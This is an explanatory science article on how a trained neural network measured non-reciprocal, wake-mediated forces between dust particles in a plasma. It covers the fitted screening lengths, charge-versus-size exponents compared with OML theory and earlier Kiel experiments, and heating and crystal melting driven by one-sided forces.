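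The most serious limitation is that R² tests only the sum of the three terms, so it can be high even when one of them is wrong. For example, a particle that circles twice a second has an acceleration of about 12.6 per second times its speed. Drag on a 9.46-micrometre sphere at 1 pascal is only 1.3 per second times its speed, or about a tenth of that acceleration. Because R² depends on squared errors, a model with no drag could still reach about 0.99. It might do even better, because the environment network could weaken the swirling push to make up for some of the missing drag. The group therefore tested the individual terms by comparing the masses implied by the drag coefficients with those implied by the forces between particles.

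## What the network found for particles at different heights

The trained interaction network gives the horizontal force between any two particles at the heights and separations that occur in the recording. *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, September 2024 version of the PNAS paper) plots this force for three particles from the 15-particle experiment. Particles 1 and 2 are nearly identical small spheres with average heights of 0.234 and 0.232 millimetres. Particle 3 is heavier and floats lower, at −0.053 millimetres on average. The group measured heights from a level inside the cloud, so some are negative.

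| Particles | Heights (mm) | Horizontal force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.15 and 0.30 | Each repels the other, but the force on the upper one is about twice as strong at the shortest separation |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 and 0.35 | The upper one attracts the lower one, and the lower one repels the upper one |
| 1 and 2 | both 0.15 | Equal repulsion |
| 1 and 3 | both 0.15 | Repulsion, with a reduced force on particle 1 that is 2.6 times the reduced force on particle 3 |

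Particles 1 and 2 have almost the same mass, so when their reduced forces differ by a factor of two, the forces themselves do too. When the particles' heights differ by 0.15 millimetres, the two force curves separate clearly only at horizontal distances below about 0.6 millimetres.

At a gap of 0.30 millimetres, the upper particle attracts the lower one, while the lower one repels the upper. The particles' charges change with depth, but a change in charge cannot reverse only one of the two forces. The reversal must come from the plasma, most likely from the ion wake below the upper particle.

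### Why the forces become equal at a distance

Wakes do not stop acting at 0.6 millimetres. The point-wake model from the earlier worked example shows why the asymmetry fades. When *ρ* is much larger than both the height gap Δ and the wake distance *h*, the force on the upper particle exceeds the force on the lower one by about

6*q̃h*Δ / ρ⁴

in the units of that example. The repulsion itself falls off roughly as 1/ρ². Doubling the separation therefore cuts the difference between the forces to a sixteenth, but the forces themselves only to about a quarter.

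With the example's values and a gap of 0.15 millimetres, the model gives a force on the upper particle that is 2.5 times the force on the lower one at a separation of 0.3 millimetres, 1.3 times at 0.6 millimetres and 1.1 times at 1.2 millimetres. The network found a ratio of about two at the shortest separation, which is close to the model's.

A ratio of 1.1 would be hard to detect. Yu and colleagues compared the network's output with the true force in their simulation, for pairs at the same height, and found errors of less than 10%. An error of 10% could hide the asymmetry at 1.2 millimetres, but it could not explain the factor of two at short range.

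### When the upper particle attracts the lower one

Nemenman said in Emory University's press release that a leading (upper) particle attracts the trailing (lower) one, while the trailing particle "always repels" the leader. The lower particle does repel the upper one in every arrangement the group plotted, but the upper particle does not always attract the lower one. For particles 1 and 2, the force on the lower one changes from repulsion to attraction at a gap somewhere between 0.15 and 0.30 millimetres. Shu and colleagues are more careful, writing that a lower particle "can be attracted" to the wake of an upper one.

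The height difference needed for attraction also depends on the horizontal separation. In the worked example, a particle 0.30 millimetres higher attracts the lower one at horizontal separations below about 0.30 millimetres. A particle 0.15 millimetres higher does so only at separations below 0.20 millimetres. Particles that repel each other seldom come this close, and the group left separations below 0.3 millimetres out of its fits, so an attraction at small height differences could exist without appearing in the curves.

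The recording contains few encounters with a large height gap between similar particles. The vertical spread in this experiment averaged 0.12 millimetres. If heights follow a bell curve and vary independently, two similar particles differ in height by at least 0.15 millimetres about 38% of the time, and by at least 0.30 millimetres about 8% of the time. They would be within 0.6 millimetres of each other horizontally only 2% to 4% of the time. The experiment included a group of five similar small spheres, which form ten pairs. By this rough estimate, the ten pairs together spent about one second of the 49-second recording in encounters that could reveal the attraction.

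Encounters between other pairs, beyond that one second, also shape the curve, because the network fits a single smooth function to particles of all sizes. The attraction is also in the same direction as in the earlier experiments on vertical pairs. Still, its exact strength and the gap at which it begins are less certain than the factor of two at the smaller gap. The other four experiments had a smaller vertical spread, so they are less suitable for checking the attraction.

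### Testing reciprocity at equal heights

The equal forces on particles 1 and 2 at the same height are weak evidence of reciprocity, because the network's design nearly guarantees them. Particles 1 and 3 provide a real test. Their curves coincide when one is scaled by 2.6, which is the ratio of their masses if the forces are equal.

The manufacturer's labelled sizes are not enough to tell whether the mass ratio is really 2.6. Spheres of 12.8 and 9.46 micrometres have a mass ratio of about 2.5, which agrees with 2.6 within the manufacturing tolerance. But the five similar small spheres in this experiment were labelled 8.00 micrometres. If particle 1 was one of them, a ratio of 2.6 would give particle 3 a mass of about 1.05 nanograms and a diameter of 11 micrometres, which is not one of the three labelled sizes.

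Stronger support comes from comparing many pairs. If the forces are reciprocal, the reduced forces on any two particles at the same height satisfy

fᵢⱼ / fⱼᵢ = mⱼ / mᵢ

Fifteen particles form 105 pairs, but their masses have only 14 independent ratios, so the results for different pairs must be consistent with one another, although nothing in the network enforces this. For example, if particle 4 has 1.5 times the mass of particle 3, the ratio of reduced forces for particles 1 and 4 must be 1.5 times the ratio for particles 1 and 3.

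The group fitted all the pairs in each experiment together at a height of 0.03 millimetres, with one mass for each particle. The resulting masses agreed with those it had calculated separately from gas drag. If the forces at equal heights differed by a factor that depended on particle size, the two sets of masses would disagree, so their agreement is much better evidence for reciprocity than the matching curves of particles 1 and 2.

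The comparison between particles 1 and 3 also probably relies on sparse data. At 0.15 millimetres, particle 3 is about 0.2 millimetres above its average height. If its vertical spread was close to the average for the experiment, it was this high only about 5% of the time.

### A stronger force deeper in the sheath

The group also used the network to calculate how the repulsion between particles 1 and 2 changes with their shared height, keeping their horizontal separation at 0.5 millimetres. The force hardly changes at greater heights, but lower down it more than doubles over a descent of 0.2 millimetres.

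Yu and colleagues attribute most of this rise to charge. The force between two identical particles is proportional to the square of their charge, so doubling the force takes about 41% more charge on each. The charge probably increases by more than that, because the effective screening length is shorter deeper in the sheath, which weakens the force. Charge increased less steeply with depth in the group's simulation, where a descent from 0.3 to 0.1 millimetres multiplies the unscreened force by only about 1.65.

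The shape of the curve also indicates where the sheath begins. Temperature and density are nearly uniform in the main body of the plasma, so a particle's charge should not depend on its height there, but they change steeply in the sheath. The group therefore places the boundary at the height where the force starts to rise. Light particles float close enough to this boundary to cross it as they bob up and down.

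Yu and colleagues describe the dust particles as non-intrusive local probes of the plasma, but tracking the dust does not measure the ions' speed. Theorists usually define the sheath edge as the height at which ions reach the Bohm speed, so the bend in the force curve may lie slightly above or below that height.

The rise spans only about twice the tracking's stated vertical resolution of 0.1 millimetres. Random errors in height would make a steep change look more gradual, so they are unlikely to have created the rise, and the true rise may be steeper.

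### The missing vertical forces

All these results concern horizontal forces. Vertically, gravity and the electric field that balances it are about 100 times as strong as the other forces on a particle, according to Yu and colleagues, so a small error in the trap's vertical force would hide the force from a neighbour. For example, a sphere that oscillates 25 times a second accelerates at about 2.5 metres per second squared when it is 0.1 millimetres from its resting height. The downward pull from a neighbour's wake in the worked example is about 0.16 metres per second squared, so a 6% error in the trap's force would be as large. The averaging window also removes nearly all of the vertical acceleration, as the previous section explained.

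The reciprocity at equal heights is therefore only horizontal, since each particle's wake can still pull the other down.

The lack of vertical forces also limits what other researchers can do with the trained network. Shu and colleagues instead used the point-wake model to simulate how small clusters of dust melt, because the process they studied depends on the total vertical force between the particles.

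### Whether the one-sided force is a new law

In Emory News' *Emory receives U.S. Genesis Mission award to speed discovery through AI* (2026), provost Badia Ahad praises Burton and Nemenman's research for showing that AI can help by "uncovering new physical laws". The trained network provides a "force law" in the sense physicists often use, a rule that gives the force between two objects in stated conditions. It does not provide a short formula like Coulomb's law, which anyone can apply to charges and distances nobody has measured.

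The network's rule applies only to the particles in one recording, at the heights and separations they reached. According to the paper, no "compact and precise mathematical expressions" exist for the forces between dust particles, and the network does not provide any.

The rule also treats each pair of particles in isolation. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* points out that neighbouring particles' positions affect both a particle's charge and the shape of its wake. A function of two particles' positions can therefore only approximate the force between them when other particles are nearby.

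Sparse identification, the method in that paper, produces an explicit formula that other researchers can read, test and reuse. The Emory network doesn't produce such a formula, but it can represent forces that a chosen library of terms would miss. Even at equal heights, the force it found departs systematically from the screened Coulomb formula. The group could see this only because it had not built that formula into the network.

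In the paper's conclusion, the group claims only to have "verified" theoretical predictions of non-reciprocal and attractive forces, and uses "discovered" only for its findings about screening and charge. Fruchart and Vitelli likewise trace wake-mediated forces in dusty plasma to earlier work, published in 1999, 2003 and 2011.

The measurement is still a substantial advance because it maps both horizontal forces continuously, which earlier experiments had not done. Nemenman said in the release that there are "very few examples" of an AI system directly finding something fundamentally new. The National Academy of Sciences also seems to have considered the work original, since it awarded it the Cozzarelli Prize, which Emory News says recognizes scientific excellence and originality.

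The finding about the one-sided force is better described as a new measurement of a known effect than as a new law. The stronger case for new physics is how the charge and the effective screening length depend on a particle's size.

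## How charge, screening and particle size enter the force

Yu and colleagues obtained each particle's mass, charge and screening length by fitting the network's force curves with the screened Coulomb formula. They used only pairs at equal heights, where the horizontal forces are reciprocal. The formula is then

mᵢfᵢⱼ = mⱼfⱼᵢ = (A/ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ)

and in theory A equals qᵢqⱼ/4πε₀. The steepness of a curve determines λ, and its overall strength determines A divided by the mass.

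For each experiment, the group calculated the curves for every pair at a height of 0.03 millimetres and at separations of 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres, then fitted them all at once by least squares. Each particle had one mass, one charge and one screening length, so a fit for 15 particles had 45 adjustable numbers to match 210 curves. For each pair, the fit used the geometric mean of the two particles' screening lengths. The group had no theoretical basis for giving each particle its own screening length. It did so because a single screening length for the whole plasma fitted poorly, and a separate one for each of the 105 pairs would have added many more adjustable numbers.

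The fit cannot determine the overall scale of the masses. The reduced force contains the ratio qᵢqⱼ/mᵢ, so dividing every charge by two and every mass by four leaves all the curves unchanged. The group therefore required the particles labelled 12.8 micrometres to have an average mass of 1.65 nanograms, the manufacturer's value. The tolerance on their diameter makes this mass uncertain by about 7% and the charges by half as much. An error in the assumed mass would multiply all the masses by one factor and all the charges by another, so it would not affect how steeply charge rises with mass.

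### What the mass check tests

Gas drag gives a second set of masses, which agreed very well with the first for the 65 particles in the five experiments. Epstein's law converts each drag coefficient γ into a diameter, and the density of the plastic then gives the mass. This calculation uses neither the electric forces nor the manufacturer's sizes.

The test is demanding because drag is only a small part of the acceleration, and a 5% error in γ becomes an error of about 15% in the mass, which depends on the cube of the diameter. The agreement supports reciprocity and is also good evidence that the networks separated drag from the other forces.

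Yu and colleagues argue that the agreement also supports A, and hence the charges, but this doesn't follow. At equal heights, the ratio of two particles' masses is the inverse ratio of their reduced forces, whatever their charges are. If the network made both forces in a pair 50% too strong, the mass ratio would stay the same. An error that grew with particle size could therefore distort the charges while leaving every mass correct.

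The 65 comparisons are also less independent than they look. Both the drag network and the interaction network identify a particle by its average height, so each must assign the same mass to two particles with the same average height. In effect, the check compares two smooth curves of mass against average height in each of five experiments.

Yu describes another check in the thesis, and this one does involve the charges. At a particle's resting height, *mg* = *qE*, where *q* is the size of its charge and *E* the strength of the field, so the fitted mass and charge give the field there. The frequency of its vertical oscillation depends on how fast the lift changes with height:

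mω² = −d(qE)/dz

where ω is the angular frequency. Since the model also gives *q* at different heights, this equation gives the slope of the field at the same place. Particles of different masses rest at different heights, so together they trace the field through the sheath. The slope of this trace should match the slopes from the individual oscillations.

In the 15-particle experiment, the two kinds of slope agreed. They would have disagreed if the fit had overestimated the charges of large particles but not those of small ones. Yu's check is therefore better evidence for the charges than the mass comparison, though only for that experiment.

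### Why the fitted screening length is short

At a height of 0.15 millimetres, the fits gave a screening length λ of 0.42 millimetres for the two similar small particles and 0.48 millimetres for the unequal pair. The group had expected 1 to 2 millimetres, the length set by electrons alone.

The ion wakes can account for much of the difference. When two particles at the same height are very close, each one's wake lies almost straight below the other and has little horizontal pull on it, so the particles repel each other with their full charges. When they are far apart, the wake's pull is nearly horizontal and cancels a fixed fraction of the repulsion. The force therefore falls faster with distance than it would without wakes, and this faster fall appears in the fit as stronger screening.

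The earlier worked example shows how large this effect can be. It has no screening, and a wake charge of half the particle's charge sits 0.15 millimetres below the particle. The wake reduces the repulsion to 64% of its full value at a separation of 0.3 millimetres and to 51% at 1.2 millimetres. A screened Coulomb force with a λ of about 1.4 millimetres would fall by the same factor between these two distances. If the plasma also has a true screening length of 0.8 millimetres, the apparent λ is about 0.63 millimetres. Adding the cutoff that spreads out the wake charge in the group's simulation lowers the apparent λ to about 0.55 millimetres.

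No single λ can describe such a force. In the unscreened example, the force falls as if λ were 0.7 millimetres at separations of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, and as if λ were 2.6 millimetres at separations of 0.6 to 1.2 millimetres. The fitted λ therefore depends on the range of separations. The experimental curves also differ visibly from the best-fitting formula, and Yu and colleagues warn that its parameters need careful interpretation.

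The group tested the wake effect in its simulation, where the true λ was 0.8 millimetres for every particle. The fit returned 0.48 to 0.52 millimetres, which is 35% to 40% too short. The same reduction would turn the expected 1 to 2 millimetres into 0.6 to 1.3 millimetres, still longer than the 0.42 millimetres found in the experiment. Either the real wakes weaken the force at long distances more than the simulated ones do, or ions provide some of the screening.

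The fitted λ also changes with height. For the two small particles, it rises near the top of the sheath and exceeds 1.2 millimetres in the plasma above. The curves end at that separation, so the fit cannot determine λ there. Ion screening alone would produce the opposite trend, since slower ions above the sheath should screen a particle better.

### Large particles and a longer reach

At 0.03 millimetres, the force between two large particles in the 15-particle experiment fell off much more slowly with distance than the force between two small ones. The fitted screening lengths differed by almost a factor of three. If the screening length were 0.4 millimetres for one pair and 1.2 millimetres for another, increasing the separation from 0.4 to 1.2 millimetres would weaken the first pair's force 33-fold and the second's 12-fold. An unscreened force would weaken ninefold.

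In the earlier thesis, Yu wrote that particle size might affect screening by ions and electrons "in new, unexpected ways". The September 2024 version of the paper instead attributes the effect of size to wakes, whose strength and extent may differ from particle to particle. In this explanation, size changes the effective force, and the plasma's own screening length need not depend on the dust.

The threefold difference in screening length is unlikely to be an artefact of the fitting procedure, which gave screening lengths only 8% apart for large and small pairs in the simulation. But every simulated particle had a wake charge in the same proportion to its own charge and at the same distance below it, so the simulation could not show whether differences between wakes would produce that difference.

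Wakes could explain the result only if a large particle's wake steepens the force's falloff less than a small particle's wake does. The group did not measure individual wakes, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

### What OML theory predicts for charge

In OML theory, the standard account of particle charging, the electron and ion currents that balance on a particle are both proportional to its surface area, so the area cancels. For a plasma at rest, the equations in Yu's thesis reduce to

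nₑvₑ e^Φ = nᵢvᵢ (1 − ΦTₑ/Tᵢ), with Φ = eV/kTₑ

where *V* is the potential of the particle's surface relative to the plasma around it, and *n*, *v* and *T* are the densities, thermal speeds and temperatures of the electrons and ions. The particle's diameter does not appear. Two spheres of different sizes in the same plasma should therefore have the same surface potential. With electrons at 1.5 electronvolts, argon ions at 0.04 and equal densities, it is about −4.1 volts.

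The theory then treats the particle as a small spherical capacitor, whose charge is

q = 2πε₀dV

Yu and colleagues printed this relation with *q* and *V* interchanged, although Yu gives it correctly in the thesis's first chapter. Since *V* is the same for both spheres, charge is proportional to diameter. Mass is proportional to the cube of the diameter, so

q ∝ m^(1/3)

In the sheath, the ions stream and outnumber the electrons, so the ion current needs a different formula, as *Determination of the levitation limits of dust particles within the sheath* explains. In OML theory, this current is still proportional to the particle's area. The sheath conditions change *V* equally for all particles at the same height.

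The capacitor relation is itself an approximation. Tang and Delzanno (2015) found in *Orbital-motion-limited theory of dust charging and plasma response* that the usual relation between charge and potential agrees with OML theory for particles much smaller than the screening length, but fails badly for particles close to that length in size. The Emory spheres have radii of 4 to 6.4 micrometres. Even if the screening length is as short as 0.2 millimetres, the usual correction for size is only 2% to 3%, far too small to change the exponent noticeably.

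### Charges that rose faster than predicted

The group fitted the charges in each experiment with the relation *q* ∝ *m*^*p*. The exponent *p* ranged from 0.30 at the lowest gas pressure to 0.80 at the highest. In a 2023 meeting abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, the group had reported a single exponent of 0.74 and concluded that particles of different sizes have different surface potentials at the same height.

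A sphere of 12.8 micrometres has 4.1 times the mass of one of 8.0 micrometres, and OML theory predicts that it carries 1.6 times the charge. An exponent of 0.30 gives a charge ratio of 1.5, which is hard to distinguish from the prediction, but an exponent of 0.80 gives 3.1. At the surface potential of −4.1 volts calculated above, the smaller sphere would carry about 11,500 surplus electrons. The larger would carry 18,400 according to OML theory and about 35,500 at an exponent of 0.80.

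The last figure is difficult to reconcile with the balance of electron and ion currents. It requires a surface potential of about −7.9 volts on the larger sphere, nearly twice that on the smaller one. In the same plasma, the larger sphere would collect about a thirteenth as many electrons per unit area and nearly twice as many ions. Ions would arrive about 25 times as often as electrons and quickly neutralize the extra charge. To sustain such a charge, some process would have to affect large and small particles differently.

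Hotter electrons alone would not explain a charge that isn't proportional to particle diameter. *The origin of large amplitude oscillations of dust particles* (2019), an earlier study from Burton's laboratory, suggests that electrons emitted by the electrode could raise the electron temperature in the sheath at low pressure and give particles more charge than expected. But two particles at the same height are exposed to the same electrons, so in OML theory both would reach the same new potential, and charge would still be proportional to diameter.

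Confusion between charge and screening length cannot explain the high exponents either. Increasing either one strengthens the distant force, so the fit could have overestimated one and underestimated the other. If the fit wrongly gave a large pair a screening length of 1.2 millimetres instead of 0.4 while matching the force at 0.3 millimetres, it would underestimate the charges by about 8%. Correcting this would raise the exponent by about 0.06.

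### An earlier result from Kiel

Carstensen, Greiner and Piel (2010), at Kiel University, had already found charges that rose too fast with size. In *Comparison of non-invasive diagnostics for particle charge and screening length*, they studied two pairs of equal plastic spheres floating side by side in argon at 4 pascals. The spheres had radii of 6 micrometres in one pair and 10 in the other.

The researchers measured each pair of spheres in two ways. First, they recorded the pair's natural vibrations for 3,000 seconds. The frequency at which the spheres swing together gives the strength of the trap, while the frequency at which their separation oscillates also depends on the repulsion between them. These frequencies and the resting separation together give a charge and a screening length, λ.

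In the second method, they rotated the upper electrode, which dragged the gas and the pair around with it. Carstensen (2013), in *Structure and Dynamics of Dust Clusters*, calls this device a dust centrifuge. The rotation drove the spheres apart. If ω₀ is the trap's angular frequency, Ω that of the rotation and *D* the separation, the repulsion on each sphere is

F(D) = m(ω₀² − Ω²)D/2

Changing the rotation speed therefore gives the force at several separations.

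| Method | Radius (µm) | Effective charge (electrons) | λ (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrations | 6 | 20,600 ± 3,100 | 0.49 ± 0.11 |
| Vibrations | 10 | 57,500 ± 13,700 | 0.86 ± 0.42 |
| Rotation | 6 | 19,500 ± 1,800 | 0.68 ± 0.18 |
| Rotation | 10 | 60,300 ± 8,300 | 0.60 ± 0.16 |

OML theory predicts that the larger spheres carry 1.67 times the charge of the smaller ones. The measured ratios were 2.8 and 3.1, which correspond to exponents of about 0.67 ± 0.18 and 0.74 ± 0.11. Carstensen and colleagues wrote that two earlier experiments had found comparable behaviour and that its cause was "not fully understood".

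The evidence on screening is weaker. Yu and colleagues cite a related 2010 article by the same three physicists as having reported that λ increases with particle size. In the conference paper, the vibration method gives a longer λ for the larger spheres, but the rotation method gives a slightly shorter one, and the error bars overlap in both cases.

### Size or height

In the Kiel comparison, the larger spheres probably floated deeper in the sheath, so the steep rise in charge could come partly from the difference in height. Yu and colleagues set out to remove this weakness.

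Height can affect a particle's charge more than size does. In *The origin of large amplitude oscillations of dust particles*, the estimated charge on a single particle rose from about 10,000 electrons at the sheath's edge to between 60,000 and 70,000 in the middle of the sheath. Experiments disagree even on the direction of the change. *Dust particle charge in plasma with ion flow and electron depletion* (2011) discusses one experiment in which particles became more negative than OML theory predicts as they approached the electrode, and another in which they became less negative.

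The Emory method avoids this problem only to the extent that particles of different sizes reach the same height. In the 15-particle experiment, the small pair used for the screening comparison floated on average about 0.2 millimetres above the chosen height of 0.03 millimetres, and the large pair about 0.2 millimetres below it. If the particles' vertical spreads were close to the average of 0.12 millimetres, each small particle was at or below the chosen height about 5% of the time, and each large one was at or above it about 6% of the time.

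The problem is much worse at the highest pressure, 1.20 pascals, where the vertical spread in the 18-particle experiment was only 0.033 millimetres. By the earlier estimate, spheres of 9.46 and 12.8 micrometres rest at heights about 0.3 millimetres apart. Whichever height the group chose for the comparison, at least one of these sizes would be four or more spreads from its usual level. Particles practically never go that far, so the network would have to extrapolate.

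Extrapolation could easily make the exponent too high. If the network did not fully separate size from height, it would attribute to size some of the extra charge that a large sphere has because it rests lower. Suppose the true exponent is 1/3 and charge rises by 40% from the higher resting level to the lower one. The 12.8-micrometre sphere would then appear to have 1.9 times the charge of the 9.46-micrometre one, which gives an exponent of about 0.70.

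The mass check makes complete confusion of this kind unlikely, but partial confusion could still have raised the exponent. If the network had returned the forces at each particle's usual height, those forces would not have been reciprocal. In the worked example, a height gap of 0.3 millimetres makes them differ by a factor of about 1.8 at a separation of 0.6 millimetres. The masses inferred from the interaction would then have been wrong by a similar factor and would have disagreed with the masses inferred from drag.

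Yu separately calculated how charge varies with height. At each height, the fit included a particle only if that height lay between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the heights it had visited. Changing the set of particles in this way may shift the charges by up to 5%. The paper's comparison of particle sizes used every particle at one height, without this restriction.

The group defends the exponents mainly with the simulation. The simulated particles had charges that were proportional to diameter and increased with depth, and the fit returned an exponent of 0.31, close to the true 1/3. It underestimated A by about 14% for one pair and individual charges by 5% to 10%, errors far too small to explain the difference between exponents of 0.33 and 0.80. But the group reported only one set of simulation parameters, so the result does not show how well the method works when particles move as little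 vertically as they did at 1.20 pascals.

### The pressure trend

The evidence that the exponent increases with pressure comes from five experiments at only three pressures, with one experiment each at the lowest and highest. Yu writes in the thesis that more data are needed to determine the relationship.

Collisions between ions and gas atoms are the obvious explanation for a pressure effect, but they should lower the exponent. An ion that hits a gas atom near a dust particle can lose enough energy to fall onto the particle, which adds to the ion current and makes the particle less negative. A larger particle captures such ions from farther away, so it should lose more charge than a small one, and the exponent should fall below 1/3. Collisions are also rare at these pressures. At 1 pascal, an argon ion typically travels several millimetres between collisions, many times the fitted screening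 length.

The number of particles and the plasma conditions differed between experiments, as did the pressure. In earlier work on pairs of particles, Yu, Cho and Burton found that the electron temperature, ion speed and plasma density all vary slightly with pressure, which makes the effect of pressure on charge hard to isolate. In OML theory, none of these changes should affect the exponent, because they act on all particles at one height.

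The particles also moved less vertically in the experiments at higher pressure, so the exponent rose as size became harder to separate from height in the data. This would happen if the two were partly confused. The experiment with the most vertical motion gave 0.30, in good agreement with OML theory, and Yu's check of the electric field also supports the charges inferred in that experiment.

These results make the exponent of 0.80 the least certain of the group's main numbers. The evidence for a departure from OML theory is stronger than the evidence for this particular value, because the Kiel experiments also found exponents well above 1/3, although they did not compare particles at the same height. An experiment at 1.20 pascals with as much vertical motion as the one at 0.75 would show whether pressure or poor coverage of the sheath causes the trend.

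No later theory or experiment appears to have explained or contradicted the exponents. The 2026 experiments of Shu and colleagues could not test them, because the masses of the spheres in each cluster varied by only a few percent.

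## How one-sided forces feed energy into the particles' motion

When two particles repel each other with equal force, they store energy as they approach and release it as they separate. This shared potential energy depends only on the particles' positions, so the forces do no net work if both particles return to where they started. Non-reciprocal forces generally have no such shared potential energy, and a round trip can leave the particles with more energy than before.

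The vertical pair that Qiao and colleagues measured is an example. When its two spheres are out of line, the upper one attracts the lower one sideways, and the lower one repels the upper. Suppose the spheres start in line and move one at a time, each by 10 micrometres, first to the right and then back.

| Step | Force from the other sphere | Work done (10⁻¹⁹ joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper sphere moves right | Repulsion, to the right | 0.5 |
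| Lower sphere moves right | Attraction, to the right | 2.2 |
| Upper sphere moves left | Repulsion, to the left | 0.5 |
| Lower sphere moves left | Attraction, to the left | 2.2 |

The force points along the direction of travel at every step, so the round trip adds 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 130 times the thermal energy kT at room temperature. If the lower sphere went first, the forces would remove the same amount. If the forces were equal and opposite, the positive and negative work would cancel.

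For two particles on a line, the forces do zero net work on every round trip only if their sum is the same at every separation. A constant sum acts like a uniform external force, which does no net work on particles that return to where they started. The self-accelerating pair in the earlier thought experiment gained energy from a constant sum because it never returned.

In a plasma, the energy comes from the ion stream. An ion that passes a stationary particle changes direction but keeps its energy. If the particle is already moving the way the ion pushes it, the ion gives it a little energy and leaves slightly slower. An ion travelling at 2 kilometres per second has about 0.8 electronvolts of energy, so the round trip in the table takes as much energy as four ions carry. At the ion density used in the earlier momentum estimate, about 80 billion ions cross each square millimetre every second.

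### The part of the force that adds energy

Any pair of forces splits into two parts:

**F**₊ = ½(**F**ᵢⱼ − **F**ⱼᵢ) and **F**₋ = ½(**F**ᵢⱼ + **F**ⱼᵢ)

The force on particle *i* is then **F**₊ + **F**₋, and the force on particle *j* is −**F**₊ + **F**₋. Only **F**₋ vanishes when the forces are reciprocal. In the earlier example with a height gap of 0.15 millimetres, the net horizontal repulsion was 2.4 units on the lower particle and 6.0 on the upper. This equals a mutual repulsion of 4.2 units plus a push of 1.8 units on each particle toward the upper particle's side.

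The rate at which the two forces do work is

P = **F**₊ · (**v**ᵢ − **v**ⱼ) + **F**₋ · (**v**ᵢ + **v**ⱼ)

The first term depends on how fast the particles approach or separate. If **F**₊ is an ordinary repulsion that depends only on distance, this term adds up to zero over a cycle. The second term depends on how the pair moves as a whole. It adds energy over a cycle if **F**₋ is stronger while the pair moves with it than against it. This requires the pair's separation and position to vary together with suitable timing.

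### Two layers at different temperatures

Ivlev, Bartnick and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Mechanics where Newton's Third Law is Broken*, worked out how such forces affect a large mixture of two species, A and B. In their model, particles of the same species interact reciprocally. When an A particle interacts with a B particle, the force on A is 1 + β times a common value, and the force on B is 1 − β times that value in the opposite direction.

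If β is the same at every distance, dividing the mass of A by 1 + β and the mass of B by 1 − β turns the equations into those of a reciprocal system. This is the same change of masses that prevents accelerations alone from revealing a constant force ratio. The system then conserves a quantity that resembles energy, and it settles into a steady state with

T_A / T_B = (1 + β) / (1 − β)

*T* is the kinetic temperature, which measures the particles' random motion, not how hot the plastic is. The temperature ratio equals the force ratio, so a species that feels twice the force of the other reaches twice the kinetic temperature. The steady state exists only for β below 1. Above 1, both forces point the same way, as in an antagonistic pair.

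If β varies with distance and nothing slows the particles, both temperatures keep rising in proportion to *t*^(2/3), where *t* is time. The heating slows because fast particles spend less time near each other. In a glancing collision, the change in the pair's overall velocity is inversely proportional to the particles' relative speed *v*, so the average energy gain per collision varies as 1/*v*². Collision frequency rises in proportion to *v*. The heating rate therefore falls as 1/*v*, or 1/√*T*, where *T* is temperature, which gives the exponent 2/3.

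Ivlev's group simulated 40,000 soft spheres without friction and found the same growth, with a temperature ratio close to the 3.1 that the theory gives for those forces. The theory treats collisions between two particles at a time, which suits hot, dilute systems. But in simulations that started cold, the temperature stayed almost level for a long time and then rose sharply. Starting slightly colder made the wait much longer. With friction, a cold system could remain in this state indefinitely.

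Friction also stops the growth in a hot system and hardly changes the temperature ratio. For a constant β and weak friction, A settles at the gas temperature divided by 1 − β, and B at the gas temperature divided by 1 + β. In a gas at 300 kelvin, a force ratio of two would keep A at 450 kelvin and B at 225 kelvin, colder than the gas.

The group had suggested measuring such temperatures in *Statistical mechanics for non-reciprocal forces* (2014), an earlier version without an experiment. For the test, it floated two kinds of plastic sphere in argon at 0.68 pascals, with sizes chosen so that both kinds would rest at nearly the same height. The upper layer consisted of 9.19-micrometre melamine-formaldehyde spheres, and the lower layer of 11.36-micrometre spheres of polystyrene, a lighter plastic. Neighbours within a layer were about 0.9 millimetres apart. Lowering the power widened the gap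 between the layers.

| Power (W) | Height gap (µm) | Upper layer (K) | Lower layer (K) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 | 1,250 | 1,100 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 150 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1.35 |

The upper layer was hotter, as the theory predicts, because the upper particle in a pair feels the stronger horizontal force. The temperature difference also grew with the gap. Ivlev and colleagues consider both predictions fully confirmed, but the measurements confirm only the direction of each effect. They did not measure β separately. For these temperatures, the formula for a constant ratio gives β of about 0.06 and 0.15. If β were proportional to the gap, it would have risen by only 36%. Changing the power also changed the charges and the wakes, which could account for the rest of the rise.

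A constant β of 0.15 would heat the upper layer only to about 350 kelvin. But wake forces become less one-sided with distance, so the particles heat up until friction stops the heating, and they can reach much higher temperatures. Fluctuating charges could also heat the particles, but the group thinks they played a minor role because the particles moved almost entirely horizontally. However, its side-view camera was not sharp enough to measure vertical speeds accurately.

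### Crystals that melt when two waves meet

Particles in a single flat layer repel one another equally in the horizontal direction, but each one's wake still pulls its neighbours down, which is enough to melt a crystal. The wakes link waves in which the particles bunch together and spread apart within the layer to waves in which they move up and down. This happens because moving a particle sideways changes the vertical pull on its neighbours, and moving it vertically changes the sideways pull.

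The two waves exchange energy efficiently only if they have the same frequency. A simplified description for a row of particles is

ẍ = −ω²x − γẋ + κz and z̈ = −ω²z − γż − κx

where *x* is the horizontal displacement at one point in the row and *z* the vertical displacement a quarter of a wavelength away. The common angular frequency is ω, the drag coefficient is γ, and κ is the strength of the link. Reciprocal forces would give the two κ terms the same sign, and the waves would only pass energy back and forth.

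When the signs are opposite, the linking force always points around a circle on a graph of *z* against *x*. Motion in the same direction as the force gains energy in every cycle, and its amplitude grows at a rate of κ/2ω − γ/2, while motion in the opposite direction dies out. Röcker and colleagues likewise describe two hybrid modes, one growing and one decaying. At 11 cycles per second with a drag coefficient of 1 per second, the link needs to be only about 1.5% as strong as the restoring force for the amplitude to grow.

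Alexei Ivlev and Gregor Morfill predicted this mode-coupling instability in 2000. In *Direct observation of mode-coupling instability in two-dimensional plasma crystals* (2010), Couëdel, Nosenko and colleagues tested the prediction with crystals of 1,000 to 15,000 plastic spheres in argon. They lowered either the radio-frequency power, which weakens the vertical trap, or the gas pressure, which reduces drag and packs the particles more tightly. In one run at 20 watts, they reduced the pressure by 0.02 pascals every five minutes. At 0.90 pascals, the centre of the crystal, where the particles were densest, began to shake horizontally and vertically. The particles' kinetic energy rose exponentially, and melting spread outward.

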